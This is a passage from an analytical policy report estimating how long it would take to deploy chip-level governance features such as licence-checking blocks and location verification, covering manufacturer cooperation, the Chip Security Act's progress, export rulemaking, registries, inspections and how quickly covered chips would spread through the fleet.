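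The claimed area is small. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 gates, or just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. If area followed the transistor count, the blocks would take up about 4 mm² of the chip's 814 mm². The true share could be higher, since logic usually takes more space per transistor than memory, and the chip also needs wiring to collect the numbers and distribute the licences. Even at several times the claimed figure, the blocks would take up a modest share of the chip.

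The effect on the schedule is likely to be much larger. Engineers have to place thousands of blocks without slowing the signals around them, then check that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks. Petrie accepts that the blocks could complicate physical design and that a flaw in one could stop legitimate use. If each of 10,000 blocks had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a manufacturing fault, nearly 10% of chips would contain at least one faulty block. Nvidia could disable the affected section if the fault were in a processor cluster, but a fault in shared routing might ruin the chip.

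Some policy choices would have to come before the design closes. Petrie wants the public key fixed in the chip's wiring so that nobody can replace it later. The authoriser would therefore have to exist and have its keys ready before tape-out. He also suggests different keys for different batches, and with fixed wiring each new key would need at least one new mask. More blocks per chip would also mean more signatures for the licensing service to produce. With 10,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block, a million chips would need about 230,000 signatures per second. The random numbers from one chip would take up 160 kB, while Petrie's estimate of about 10 kB fits a design with fewer than 1,000 blocks.

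Thousands of copies protect against physical edits but not against an error that all the copies share. Petrie therefore proposes several kinds of block. One replaces the random number with a counter in memory that the chip can write only once, another uses a different type of encryption, and a third compares parts of a long secret without any encryption. Each kind adds logic to design and verify, and the last two need a trusted facility to load secrets into the chip before sale. A smaller first version with one kind of block would be quicker to develop but would rely more on that design being correct.

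Petrie cites earlier work on compact signature checkers and random-number circuits, but he reports no simulation, prototype or test chip for the complete block he proposes. A cautious plan would first build the blocks into a small test chip and let specialists attack it, which might take a year. Waiting for the results before accepting the blocks would lengthen a designer's schedule from 26–38 months to 38–50. Work that began in October 2026 would then lead to large shipments between December 2029 and December 2030, or up to a year later if so many changes had to wait for a new architecture.

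Petrie wrote in September 2025 that the blocks could help protect "the next generation of AI accelerators". Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, had taped out by August, so the proposal came too late for it. Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years and needs substantial work from the leading designers. The off-switch estimate therefore starts only when one of those companies agrees to do that work or a government requires it.

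## How far estimates depend on the manufacturer's cooperation

An estimate that starts when a chip designer agrees to do the work leaves out the time needed to get that agreement. Most estimates for firmware and new silicon have this gap, and embedded off-switches are an extreme case. CNAS expected the companies that build and sell AI chips to do the large majority of the research and development, because the features have to work on commercial products. An estimator therefore has to forecast a company's decision as well as the engineering.

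### What only the designer can do

Outsiders cannot easily replace the designer's signing keys, design files and test data. Nvidia could not lend out its signing key, because anyone who held it could sign any firmware for every chip that accepts the key. Customers would blame Nvidia if firmware it had signed halted their data centres, so the company would want to run its own tests even if outsiders had written all the code.

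Design files describe each circuit and its connections. Without them, outside engineers have to rely on published documents, experiments and microscope images, which are usually not enough to show that no workload can bypass a meter. Even simple facts can be missing, such as how much protected memory the H100 has free.

Test data show how chips behave at different temperatures, voltages and ages. Outsiders can rent chips and run their own tests, but Tee and Happel had only 24 H200s for their fingerprinting experiment, while a manufacturer tests every chip it sells. If a new feature wrongly stops one chip in 10,000, the manufacturer is much more likely to notice than an outsider is.

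### Writing the condition into an estimate

Manufacturers can cooperate to different degrees, and each lead time applies only to a particular degree.

| What the manufacturer does | What becomes possible | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Location software that uses existing attestation, and monitors around the machine | A rudimentary H100 prototype already exists |
| Gives outsiders technical documents and access to data links | A guarantee processor that can read the accelerator's traffic | 2–4 years from the launch of a large project |
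| Reviews, tests and signs new firmware | Licence checks on suitable chips already sold | 12 months at best |
| Reserves space in a future chip | A dedicated licence checker or protected meter | 26–38 months to large shipments |

An estimate for licensing firmware might read: "Nvidia could release this firmware for the H100 within 12 months of agreeing to a written specification. Without Nvidia's agreement, outside engineers could finish a design in that time but could not install it on ordinary chips." From this wording, a policymaker can see when the 12 months begin and what happens if Nvidia never agrees.

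A planner who needs a calendar date also has to estimate when the company will start. Suppose a designer that starts work has a 10% chance of finishing within 6 months and an 80% chance of finishing within 24. The planner thinks there is a 30% chance that the company starts now, a 50% chance that it starts in 18 months because of a new rule, and a 20% chance that it does not start within two years. The chance that the feature is ready in 24 months is:

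(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.29

The engineering estimate alone would have suggested 80%. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about the company's decision, and more research on the circuits would not reduce that uncertainty.

### What outsiders can do first

CNAS recommended that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fund work that companies could adopt later. University and commercial laboratories could develop enclosures, while NIST wrote technical standards and reference implementations, which are working examples for companies to copy. CNAS also proposed a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security hardware of current AI chips. Contestants would need only chips already on sale, and their results could supply the missing figure for the cost of an attack per chip.

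This work can shorten the designer's part but not replace it. If a designer needs three months to agree on a specification, five to write the firmware and four to test it, the project takes 12 months. A finished standard and well-reviewed sample code might save five of those months, but the designer would still need about seven to adapt the code to its own circuits and test it.

Chip owners who want a feature to work can also act without the designer. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge as saying that Google tracks its in-house AI chips and others across its data centres for security. This is good evidence that tracking works when the owner wants accurate locations, but weak evidence that it would catch smugglers, who would want the locations to be false.

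### The dispute over location checks

The longest public argument about feasibility concerns the location requirements in the Chip Security Act. On 5 May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, also said that the technology existed, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster. Nvidia had publicly claimed that it could not track its products after sale, and it declined to comment on the story. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the bill in the House on 15 May.

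According to former congressional staffers who spoke to Semafor, Nvidia told Congress in 2025 that it could not meet the requirement. They recalled the company saying that tracking would need entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarises the Semafor report, adds that Nvidia had been demonstrating location software privately for months before it confirmed to Reuters in December 2025 that the software existed.

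On 3 March 2026, three months after that confirmation, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main US chip industry trade group, opposed the bill. Its president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing such features into law could damage global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026).

Foster gave a different account of the industry's view in an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He said that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told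 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" location technology to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This public statement is firmer evidence than Foster's recollection. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

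### What each party knows and wants

Nvidia knows the most about its chips, but it has the most to lose from a rule that makes them harder to sell. Its sales in China were $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Reuters. If the staffers' account is right, Nvidia's claim that tracking needed entirely new technology was wrong or became outdated within months. Its warning about false locations was more reasonable, because owners might extract the chips' keys.

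Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has sat on the SIA's board since 2018. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* quotes an unnamed former SIA official who said the group came to echo Nvidia. The official may have had a grievance, and other members have their own reasons to oppose the bill. Still, an estimator should not count Nvidia's doubts and the SIA's as independent evidence, even though the SIA can draw on engineers from many companies.

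Foster understands chip design better than most legislators, but he is a cosponsor who wants the bill to pass. In May 2025, he told Reuters that lawmakers were only then ready for more detailed discussions with chip makers about how to implement the requirements, so his claim that the technology existed came before at least some of those talks. His later account is more specific about who said what, but it is still one person's memory of private conversations.

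It is also unclear what Nvidia's staff meant by "this". According to Newsroom America, the bill as drafted would accept site inspections or company declarations as well as signals from the chips, so they may have meant that Nvidia could comply in the easiest of these ways. Even if they meant signals from the chips, Foster reported no date, error rate or level of security. His account supports the claim that Nvidia could build something but gives no lead time for it.

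Supporters outside Congress have interests too. The CAIS Action Fund campaigns for the bill, and GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology, signed an industry letter supporting it in June 2026, as NBC News reported. The experts Reuters interviewed had less obvious interests, though Reuters did not name all of them. The Argentine news site Infobae reports a September 2026 finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that signals from the chips were the cheapest of the bill's options. That finding is about cost and does not show how well the signals would work against a determined smuggler.

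### Why both sides can be right

Researchers often call a feature feasible once it has worked on a few chips, but a manufacturer may mean that it can promise the feature to every customer without blocking legitimate work. If researchers test a location check on 50 chips and none fails, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 6%. A manufacturer with a million chips in use would have to plan for up to 60,000 failures until it had better data. The company could therefore correctly call the check untested even after the researchers had correctly reported that it works.

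Estimates depend just as much on who might try to defeat the feature. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", while Nvidia has reportedly warned that the check would be easy to fool. Both can be true, because a company can develop software that a skilled owner can defeat. Difficulty also depends on the task. Foster told Reuters that preventing unlicensed chips from starting up would be more complex than checking where they are.

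Some objections concern whether the feature is desirable rather than feasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that hostile hackers could exploit a location mechanism to find chips in sensitive US systems or even disable them. If engineers take this risk seriously, the estimate needs more time for security testing.

A July 2025 revision of the bill, which the House Rules Committee posted, would also give the word "feasible" legal force by limiting the location requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. It would require chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which may leave more room for measures outside the chip. Under this wording, a company that persuaded officials that signals from chips were not feasible might have to provide only inspections or declarations.

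An estimator can use a feasibility claim only if it specifies the number of chips, the acceptable error rate, the adversary and the date. Public evidence now supports the feasibility of a basic check on recent Nvidia chips whose owners cooperate, but it does not yet show that all manufacturers could offer one.

### Paying for cooperation with market access

Chip companies have little commercial reason to build features that restrict their own customers. CNAS's main answer was an advance export market commitment. An ordinary advance market commitment is a binding promise that a product will have a buyer if someone develops it, and governments have used such promises to encourage new vaccines. In CNAS's version, the US Commerce Department would offer access to export markets instead of money:

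1. The department, working with intelligence and homeland security officials, decides which attackers a chip must withstand in a given market.
2. It publishes the security features that a chip would need there.
3. It promises companies that build those features better access, such as easier licences for lower-risk customers in China or no extension of controls to new countries.
4. The companies pay for the engineering and receive the access once their products qualify.

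The public would pay little directly, but the promise has to be worth more to a company than what it could get without building anything. Its expected gain is:

(chance of access with the feature − chance without it) × profit from access − cost of the feature

Suppose access would bring a company $1 billion in profit and the feature would cost $50 million. If the chance of access is 90% with the feature and 20% without it, the expected gain from adding the feature is $650 million. If the company thinks it has an 80% chance of access without the feature, the gain falls to $50 million. Uncertainty about whether the next administration would keep the promise would reduce the gain further. The offer would also do little to persuade companies that design chips mainly for their own data centres and sell few abroad.

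No US administration appears to have made such a commitment by December 2026. Nvidia's H200 sales to China were an obvious opportunity, because the government controlled access to a market that Nvidia wanted and the H200 already supports attestation. President Trump agreed to the sales in December 2025. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Trump saw less risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems. A year later, Representative Gregory Meeks said Teter had told lawmakers in a closed hearing that the government received a 25% tariff in exchange. According to The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Meeks also said Teter knew of no checks on where the H200s had gone after shipment.

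The licence terms that officials negotiated with Nvidia in January 2026 concerned customers, as far as the Semafor report describes them. Officials wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia pushed to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. The government used market access to bargain over money and customer checks, and Nvidia learned that it could reach the Chinese market without adding a security feature.

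Pressure may have worked better than rewards. On 30 November 2026, days before Huang was due to testify, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its location tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described the company's new openness to export limits as a notable shift. The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to Congress and to the smuggling scandal. But it had already built the tool, so the episode shows how quickly it could change a sales condition, not how quickly it could develop a feature. For work that has not begun, an estimator should measure lead time from a specific commitment, such as a signed licence condition or a law with a deadline, and treat a company's general support only as making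 such a commitment more likely.

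## Lead times for rules, registries and inspections

Officials need institutions that can use a governance feature once it is built. If a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre stops responding to location checks, for example, someone has to know that the chip belonged there, have the legal power to question its owner and be able to send an inspector. The engineering estimates mostly leave out the time needed to set this up, which for a software feature can be longer than the programming time.

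### What has to exist outside the chip

A US rule on exported chips could need up to eight things besides the chips themselves.

| Requirement | Who would provide it | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Congress, or BIS under its existing export powers | Nothing |
| Technical standard | Commerce Department, with help from NIST | A decision about which adversary the feature must withstand |
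| Registry of chips and owners | BIS, with data from designers, resellers and owners | Power to demand the data |
| Trusted servers | Chip designers or a contractor | A standard for timing, signatures and error rates |
| Body that issues licences | BIS or another regulator with its own signing key | Legal authority, and rules for refusing a licence |
| Inspectors | BIS officers or approved auditors | A registry, and permission to enter the site |
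| Red-team testing | Independent laboratories | A working version of the feature |
| Agreement with allied states | State Department and BIS | A US position on what allies should do |

Unlike location checks, offline licensing needs a licensing body, and the government must choose it before the engineers finish because Petrie's designs build the regulator's public key into the firmware or the chip. A government that had not chosen its regulator by then would delay the firmware release or the tape-out.

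Compulsory measures need legal authority first, but some other work can start while legislators are still debating. NIST can draft a standard, diplomats can talk to host governments, and laboratories can attack prototypes. The registry is the most urgent task, because each month of sales without one adds chips that officials must later trace through resellers.

### The Chip Security Act up to December 2026

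The history of the Chip Security Act gives dates for the legal part of this work:

- 8 May 2025: Senator Cotton introduces the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of enactment.
- July 2025: The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed redraft, extends the deadline to one year and adds audits and company certifications as ways to comply.
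- 26 March 2026: Committee members vote to advance the bill, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).
- 28 June 2026: Representative Huizenga offers a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).
- 15 July 2026: A press article reposted as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill will include the Act.
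- November 2026: The Senate's version now contains it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agrees to put the Act in the final defence package. His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

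As of 4 December 2026, leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill and Congress had not passed it. It looked likely to become law, since Congress has passed one every year for half a century, but the Trump administration had not endorsed the chip measures as of early November. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed little, so the June amendment is the best available guide to the final terms.

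The bill took more than ten months to get through committee and nearly nineteen to get Scott's approval. IAPS's best case for location software was six months, and Avellar and Grunewald expected companies and regulators to need about a year. Programmers who started when Cotton introduced the bill could therefore have finished the software before Congress finished with the bill. If the president signs the bill in mid-December 2026 and the Commerce Department uses the full year allowed, the requirement will start about 31 months after introduction, roughly five times IAPS's best case.

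Companies can develop software while legislation is being debated, as Nvidia did with its location software while a bill was before Congress. But a chip designer is unlikely to reserve space for a new circuit before anyone has specified what it must do, so most of the 26–38 months needed for a new block come after the legal delay.

The nineteen-month figure also calls for caution because it comes from a bill that reached the final stage, and most bills never become law. A forecast made in May 2025 would have needed to include the probability that the bill would fail, as well as the time it would take to pass. The Act came close to enactment only after a scandal at Nvidia had increased support for export controls.

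### Deadlines after enactment

The June amendment sets a sequence of deadlines. The dates in the table assume that the president signs on 18 December 2026. He signed the previous year's defence act on 18 December 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

| Step | Deadline after enactment | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 16 July 2027 |
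| Commerce publishes a proposed rule | 270 days | 14 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips | One year | 18 December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 18 December 2028 |
| Commerce's power to require mechanisms from that assessment ends | Four years | 18 December 2030 |

If officials used all the time available, the final rule would come only 95 days after the proposed one. With 60 days for public comments, they would have 35 days to read the comments and finish the text. Exporters would learn the details about three months before the requirement began, which is too little time for a company starting from nothing. Commerce would have to publish early, delay compliance or accept methods that companies already use.

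The 210-day report could matter more than the final deadline. The committee's March text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment instead requires action to the extent consistent with the report's recommendations, so if Commerce recommends only company attestations, the rule need not go further. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, considers the deadlines far too long but notes that they are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

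Commerce would have two years after its assessment to require stronger mechanisms. Even the fastest new circuit block takes longer than that, so a designer that waited for the assessment would miss the deadline unless the mechanism needed only firmware or an enclosure.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, and its requirements do not apply to chips in the United States. They take effect when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The requirements therefore would not seem to cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner, although Commerce could still record it. Commerce could also waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and the department met two further conditions.

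### Audits, attestations and timed replies

Companies could satisfy the June text in several ways, which need very different preparation.

| Method | What the government needs beforehand | What mainly determines the lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic attestation by a US-headquartered company or another reliable entity that it can account for its chips | A standard form and a check that the company controls the chips | Time to write the rule |
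| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | A list of chips, trained auditors and access to the site | Hiring, and permission from owners and host states |
| Signed replies to a trusted landmark server | Servers, error limits and a procedure for failed checks | Testing, and installation by owners |
| Another mechanism that Commerce accepts | Depends on the mechanism | Time to evaluate it |

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept attestations from a US cloud company operating in Germany but require timed replies from a small Malaysian provider's chips. The Act could therefore be fully in force without any chip replying to a landmark server, so the statutory deadline is not a reliable estimate of when location verification will arrive.

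Attestation needs the least preparation, but the party providing the evidence has an interest in reporting no losses. Audits give independent evidence if they are unannounced. Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which would let an owner move incriminating equipment before a visit. The smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case exploited a similar weakness by moving the chips after the inspection.

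If inspectors come on the same date every year, a smuggler who ships the chips the next day has almost twelve months before the next inspection. If visits fall at random and average two a year, the expected wait is six months, and there is about a 15% chance of a visit within the first month. Commerce could require surprise visits in its rule without new technology, but it would need more inspectors and contracts that let them in at short notice.

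### How quickly BIS can write a rule

In November 2026, BIS put a complicated rule into force within days of announcing it. The rule restricts remote access, in which companies in China and other embargoed countries rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. BIS released the rule on 16 November, put it into effect on publication on 19 November, and invited comments until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An interim final rule like this one applies while the agency is still collecting comments. A licence is now required when a data centre gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

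The rule presumably took much longer than three days to prepare, since the National Law Review calls it "long-awaited". BIS described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government. It adds that BIS had earlier supported a new statute on remote access, apparently because the agency thought its existing powers were insufficient. Officials saved time by not waiting for that statute, but they may have made the rule easier to challenge in court.

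Intervals for other recent rules vary more widely. BIS published a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports in January 2025 and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It formally withdrew the rule only in the November 2026 package. The government's procurement rule-makers, a separate body, took longer. Congress restricted federal purchases of certain Chinese chips in December 2022, and a proposed rule followed on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*.

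| Rule | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Release of the text | Legal effect | 3 days |
| Biden-era chip export rule | Publication | Date for compliance | 4 months |
| Chip Security Act, June text | Enactment | Final rule | Up to 12 months |
| Outbound investment (previous defence act) | Enactment | Deadline for implementation | 450 days |
| Withdrawal of the Biden-era rule | Announcement | Formal withdrawal | 18 months |
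| Federal purchases of Chinese chips | Enactment | Proposed rule only | 38 months |

Congress allowed 450 days even to change the existing outbound investment rules, 85 more than Commerce would get to create a new system for chips. The purchasing rule's timeline is a better guide to the worst case than to how long BIS would take, because that rule reaches nearly every federal contract for electronics.

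The remote-access rule relies on work that exporters and BIS already do, such as licence applications and customer checks. A chip security rule that accepted audits and attestations would rely on similar work. One that required timed replies would also need an error limit, a list of trusted servers and a procedure for chips that fail. Twelve months is a reasonable estimate for a rule based on paperwork, if the administration wants it. A technical rule could easily take longer unless NIST or another agency had a draft standard ready.

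### Staff for licences, checks and investigations

The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of only 10 more full-time employees under the committee's version of the Chip Security Act (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The listed tasks do not include visiting data centres abroad, although the bill names on-site audits as one way to comply. The estimate is plausible if companies pay for the auditors, but too low if BIS officers have to count the chips themselves.

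Suppose 500 foreign data centres hold controlled chips, and two inspectors visit each site twice a year, spending a week on each visit, including travel and the report. The programme would need 2,000 person-weeks of work a year, or about 45 inspectors working 44 weeks each, not counting managers, interpreters and anyone who follows up on missing chips. One surprise visit a year to the riskiest 100 sites would need only about five inspectors.

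New duties would also overlap. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the remote-access rule gives data centre operators already above the threshold 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December, BIS would be handling those applications during the first months of work on its 210-day report. The remote-access rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

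The Commerce Department can approve large volumes of chip exports quickly when the political decision is clear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026, about five months after President Trump agreed to H200 sales to China, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The New York Times found that some of the roughly two dozen approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or military suppliers. Fast approval therefore does not show that officials had time to examine each buyer closely.

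Investigations take longer. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. The department says it followed proper procedure, but political considerations may have lengthened this case. Even so, a planner should not assume that a failed location check would lead to a penalty within weeks. Better evidence from the chips could shorten the search for missing hardware, but agents would still have to establish who moved it.

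### Building the registry

Timed replies and audits both depend on a record of which chips should be where. The June amendment would let Commerce keep such a record, with the location and current user of each exported chip, and demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain, but it sets no deadline. The Congressional Budget Office expects companies to have the information readily available, so the slow part is probably agreeing on a format, combining records from many firms and correcting errors.

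Other rules may already be producing partial records. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt from the new licences in the five countries but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These records would help officials find gaps in a register of individual chips but would not replace one.

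Planners can reasonably assume that a register of new exports would be working 6–12 months after the government gains the legal power to require it, because the designer knows the identity and first buyer of every chip it sells. Registering chips already abroad could take another year or more, because some will have passed through resellers that kept poor records or have since closed, and smugglers will not come forward. Starting with new sales would give inspectors a register to use while officials traced older ones.

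With a register, inspectors need not examine every chip. If they pick chips at random from an owner's list, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If 5% of a large data centre's chips are missing, inspectors who check 59 listed chips at random have a 95% chance of discovering that some are missing. If only 1% are missing, they have to check 299 for the same chance. The calculation works only if the list of chips is right and the inspectors confirm each chip's identity, preferably by attestation rather than from a label that the owner could copy.

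Errors in the register also create work. A 0.5% error rate in a register of a million chips would leave 5,000 wrong entries, many of which would look like smuggling until someone checked them. Honest owners should therefore start making routine corrections before officials use the register to impose penalties.

### Access to sites in other countries

US inspectors have no general right to enter a foreign data centre. For new chips, the quickest route is probably for exporters to write a right of inspection into their sales contracts, and auditors from the host country could do the inspections. Official inspections need the host government's consent. Washington could offer easier licences in return, since the June amendment asks Commerce to recommend more flexible controls for countries that use chips with security mechanisms. Under the remote-access rule, Commerce could also put pressure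 on countries that tolerate evasion, with measures such as import restrictions.

These arrangements cover smuggling from countries that want to keep buying American chips. An agreement between rivals such as the United States and China would need inspectors both sides trusted, and neither government would likely accept the other's export officers in that role. Scher and Thiergart's estimates start only after governments have committed, so negotiations would add to the lead time.

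The Chemical Weapons Convention is a rough precedent for creating an international inspectorate. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, when its inspection organisation was established. Governments spent most of those four years waiting for 65 states to ratify, while a preparatory commission planned procedures and trained inspectors. An AI agreement between a few states might need fewer ratifications, but its inspectors would also have to learn to check computation without seeing the models and data, which has no settled method yet.

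Some evidence must be collected before a treaty because nobody could reconstruct it afterwards. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting method requires measuring each chip before sale. Checks for tampering during manufacture, which Ilhan and colleagues survey, may depend on factory access or on samples kept from the same production run. Sales records are easiest to collect while resellers still have them. Governments could keep this evidence under their own control and share it only after reaching an agreement, so collecting it early would not commit them to one.

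## From separate lead times to a date of wide coverage

To turn these lead times into a date, a planner has to find the earliest day a feature could be ready and then estimate how long it would take to reach most chips in use. Adding up all the lead times would give a date that is much too late, because many of the tasks can run at the same time.

### The critical path

A project's critical path is the longest chain of tasks in which each task has to wait for the one before. Its length determines the earliest possible finishing date. To find it, a planner works out when each task can finish:

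finish of a task = its own duration + the latest finish among the tasks it waits for

The table assumes that a chip designer starts work on a location check the same day the Commerce Department starts work on an export rule. It uses the software durations from the earlier 13-month example and allows a year for the department's work. All figures are in months.

| Task | Waits for | Duration | Finish if owners install at once | Finish if owners wait for the rule |
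|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and landmarks | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Testing | Code and landmarks | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Final export rule | Nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Installation by owners | Testing, and in the last column also the rule | 6 | 13 | 18 |

If owners install the software as soon as it passes its tests, the rule's timing does not affect how long the project takes. If they wait until the rule requires them to install it, the project takes 18 months, and finishing the rule three months sooner would save three months.

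Suppose three tasks follow one another and each takes 12 months, give or take 6. If their errors are unrelated, the total is 36 months, give or take about 10. Adding the low ends and the high ends gives a wider range of 18 to 54 months, but all three tasks are then unlikely to run fast or slow together. A common cause, such as a reluctant manufacturer, would make the total more uncertain.

Parallel tasks have the opposite problem. If three independent tasks each have an 80% chance of finishing by June and the next step needs all of them, there is only a 51% chance that it can start then. A schedule built from the likely date of each task will therefore usually be too optimistic.

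### How quickly new chips displace old ones

Suppose that every accelerator sold after a certain day has the feature, and that the total computing power of all accelerators grows by a factor *G* each year. After *t* years the total is *G*^*t* times its original size, and the original chips still supply one unit of it. The covered share is therefore:

1 − 1/*G*^*t*

Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to the end of 2024. Its newer estimate for all the major chip designers is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100.

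| Yearly growth factor | Basis | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Illustrative slowdown | 33% | 56% | 70% | 5.7 |
| 2.3 | Nvidia chips since 2019 | 57% | 81% | 92% | 2.8 |
| 2.7 | Low end, all designers | 63% | 86% | 95% | 2.3 |
| 3.3 | Central estimate, all designers | 70% | 91% | 97% | 1.9 |
| 4.1 | High end, all designers | 76% | 94% | 99% | 1.6 |

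The 3.3 figure comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales, which grow at the same rate as the total stock only when growth is steady. A direct estimate of the stock's growth is slightly lower. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025 and seemed likely to grow about as fast in 2026.

Nvidia's past chip generations provide a test of the formula. Hopper chips supplied 3% of Nvidia's total computing power in early 2023, 49% a year later and 77% at the end of 2024. The total grew about 1.9-fold in the first year and 4-fold over the whole period, so the formula predicts shares of 47% and 75%. The formula was less accurate for the previous generation, Ampere. Nvidia's total grew about 2.65-fold in the year from spring 2020, which implies a 62% share for Ampere, but the actual share was 49%. Nvidia was still selling older Volta chips,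 whose combined computing power rose by about 40% that year. The formula works only once *every* new chip has the feature, which can be several months after the first one ships.

These are shares of computing power, and the shares by number of chips are lower. Epoch AI counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so if B200s supply half the computing power in a fleet and H100s the other half, only 29% of the chips are B200s. An agreement about large training runs can use the share of computing power, but an inspector looking for smuggled chips has to count chips.

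### Chips that never get the feature

Retirement and retrofitting both reduce the number of old chips without the feature. If *u* is the fraction of the old stock that is still in use and still lacks it, the covered share becomes:

1 − *u*/*G*^*t*

Chip lifetimes matter most when growth is slow. If half the old chips retire within three years, coverage rises from 70% to 85% at a growth factor of 1.5, but only from 97% to 99% at a growth factor of 3.3.

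There is little public evidence about how long accelerators last. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) still counted about 41,000 A100s in the clusters it tracks, six years after Nvidia launched that generation. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years. When the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of the chips are less than a year old, and few of those will retire soon. The calendars below therefore assume no retirement.

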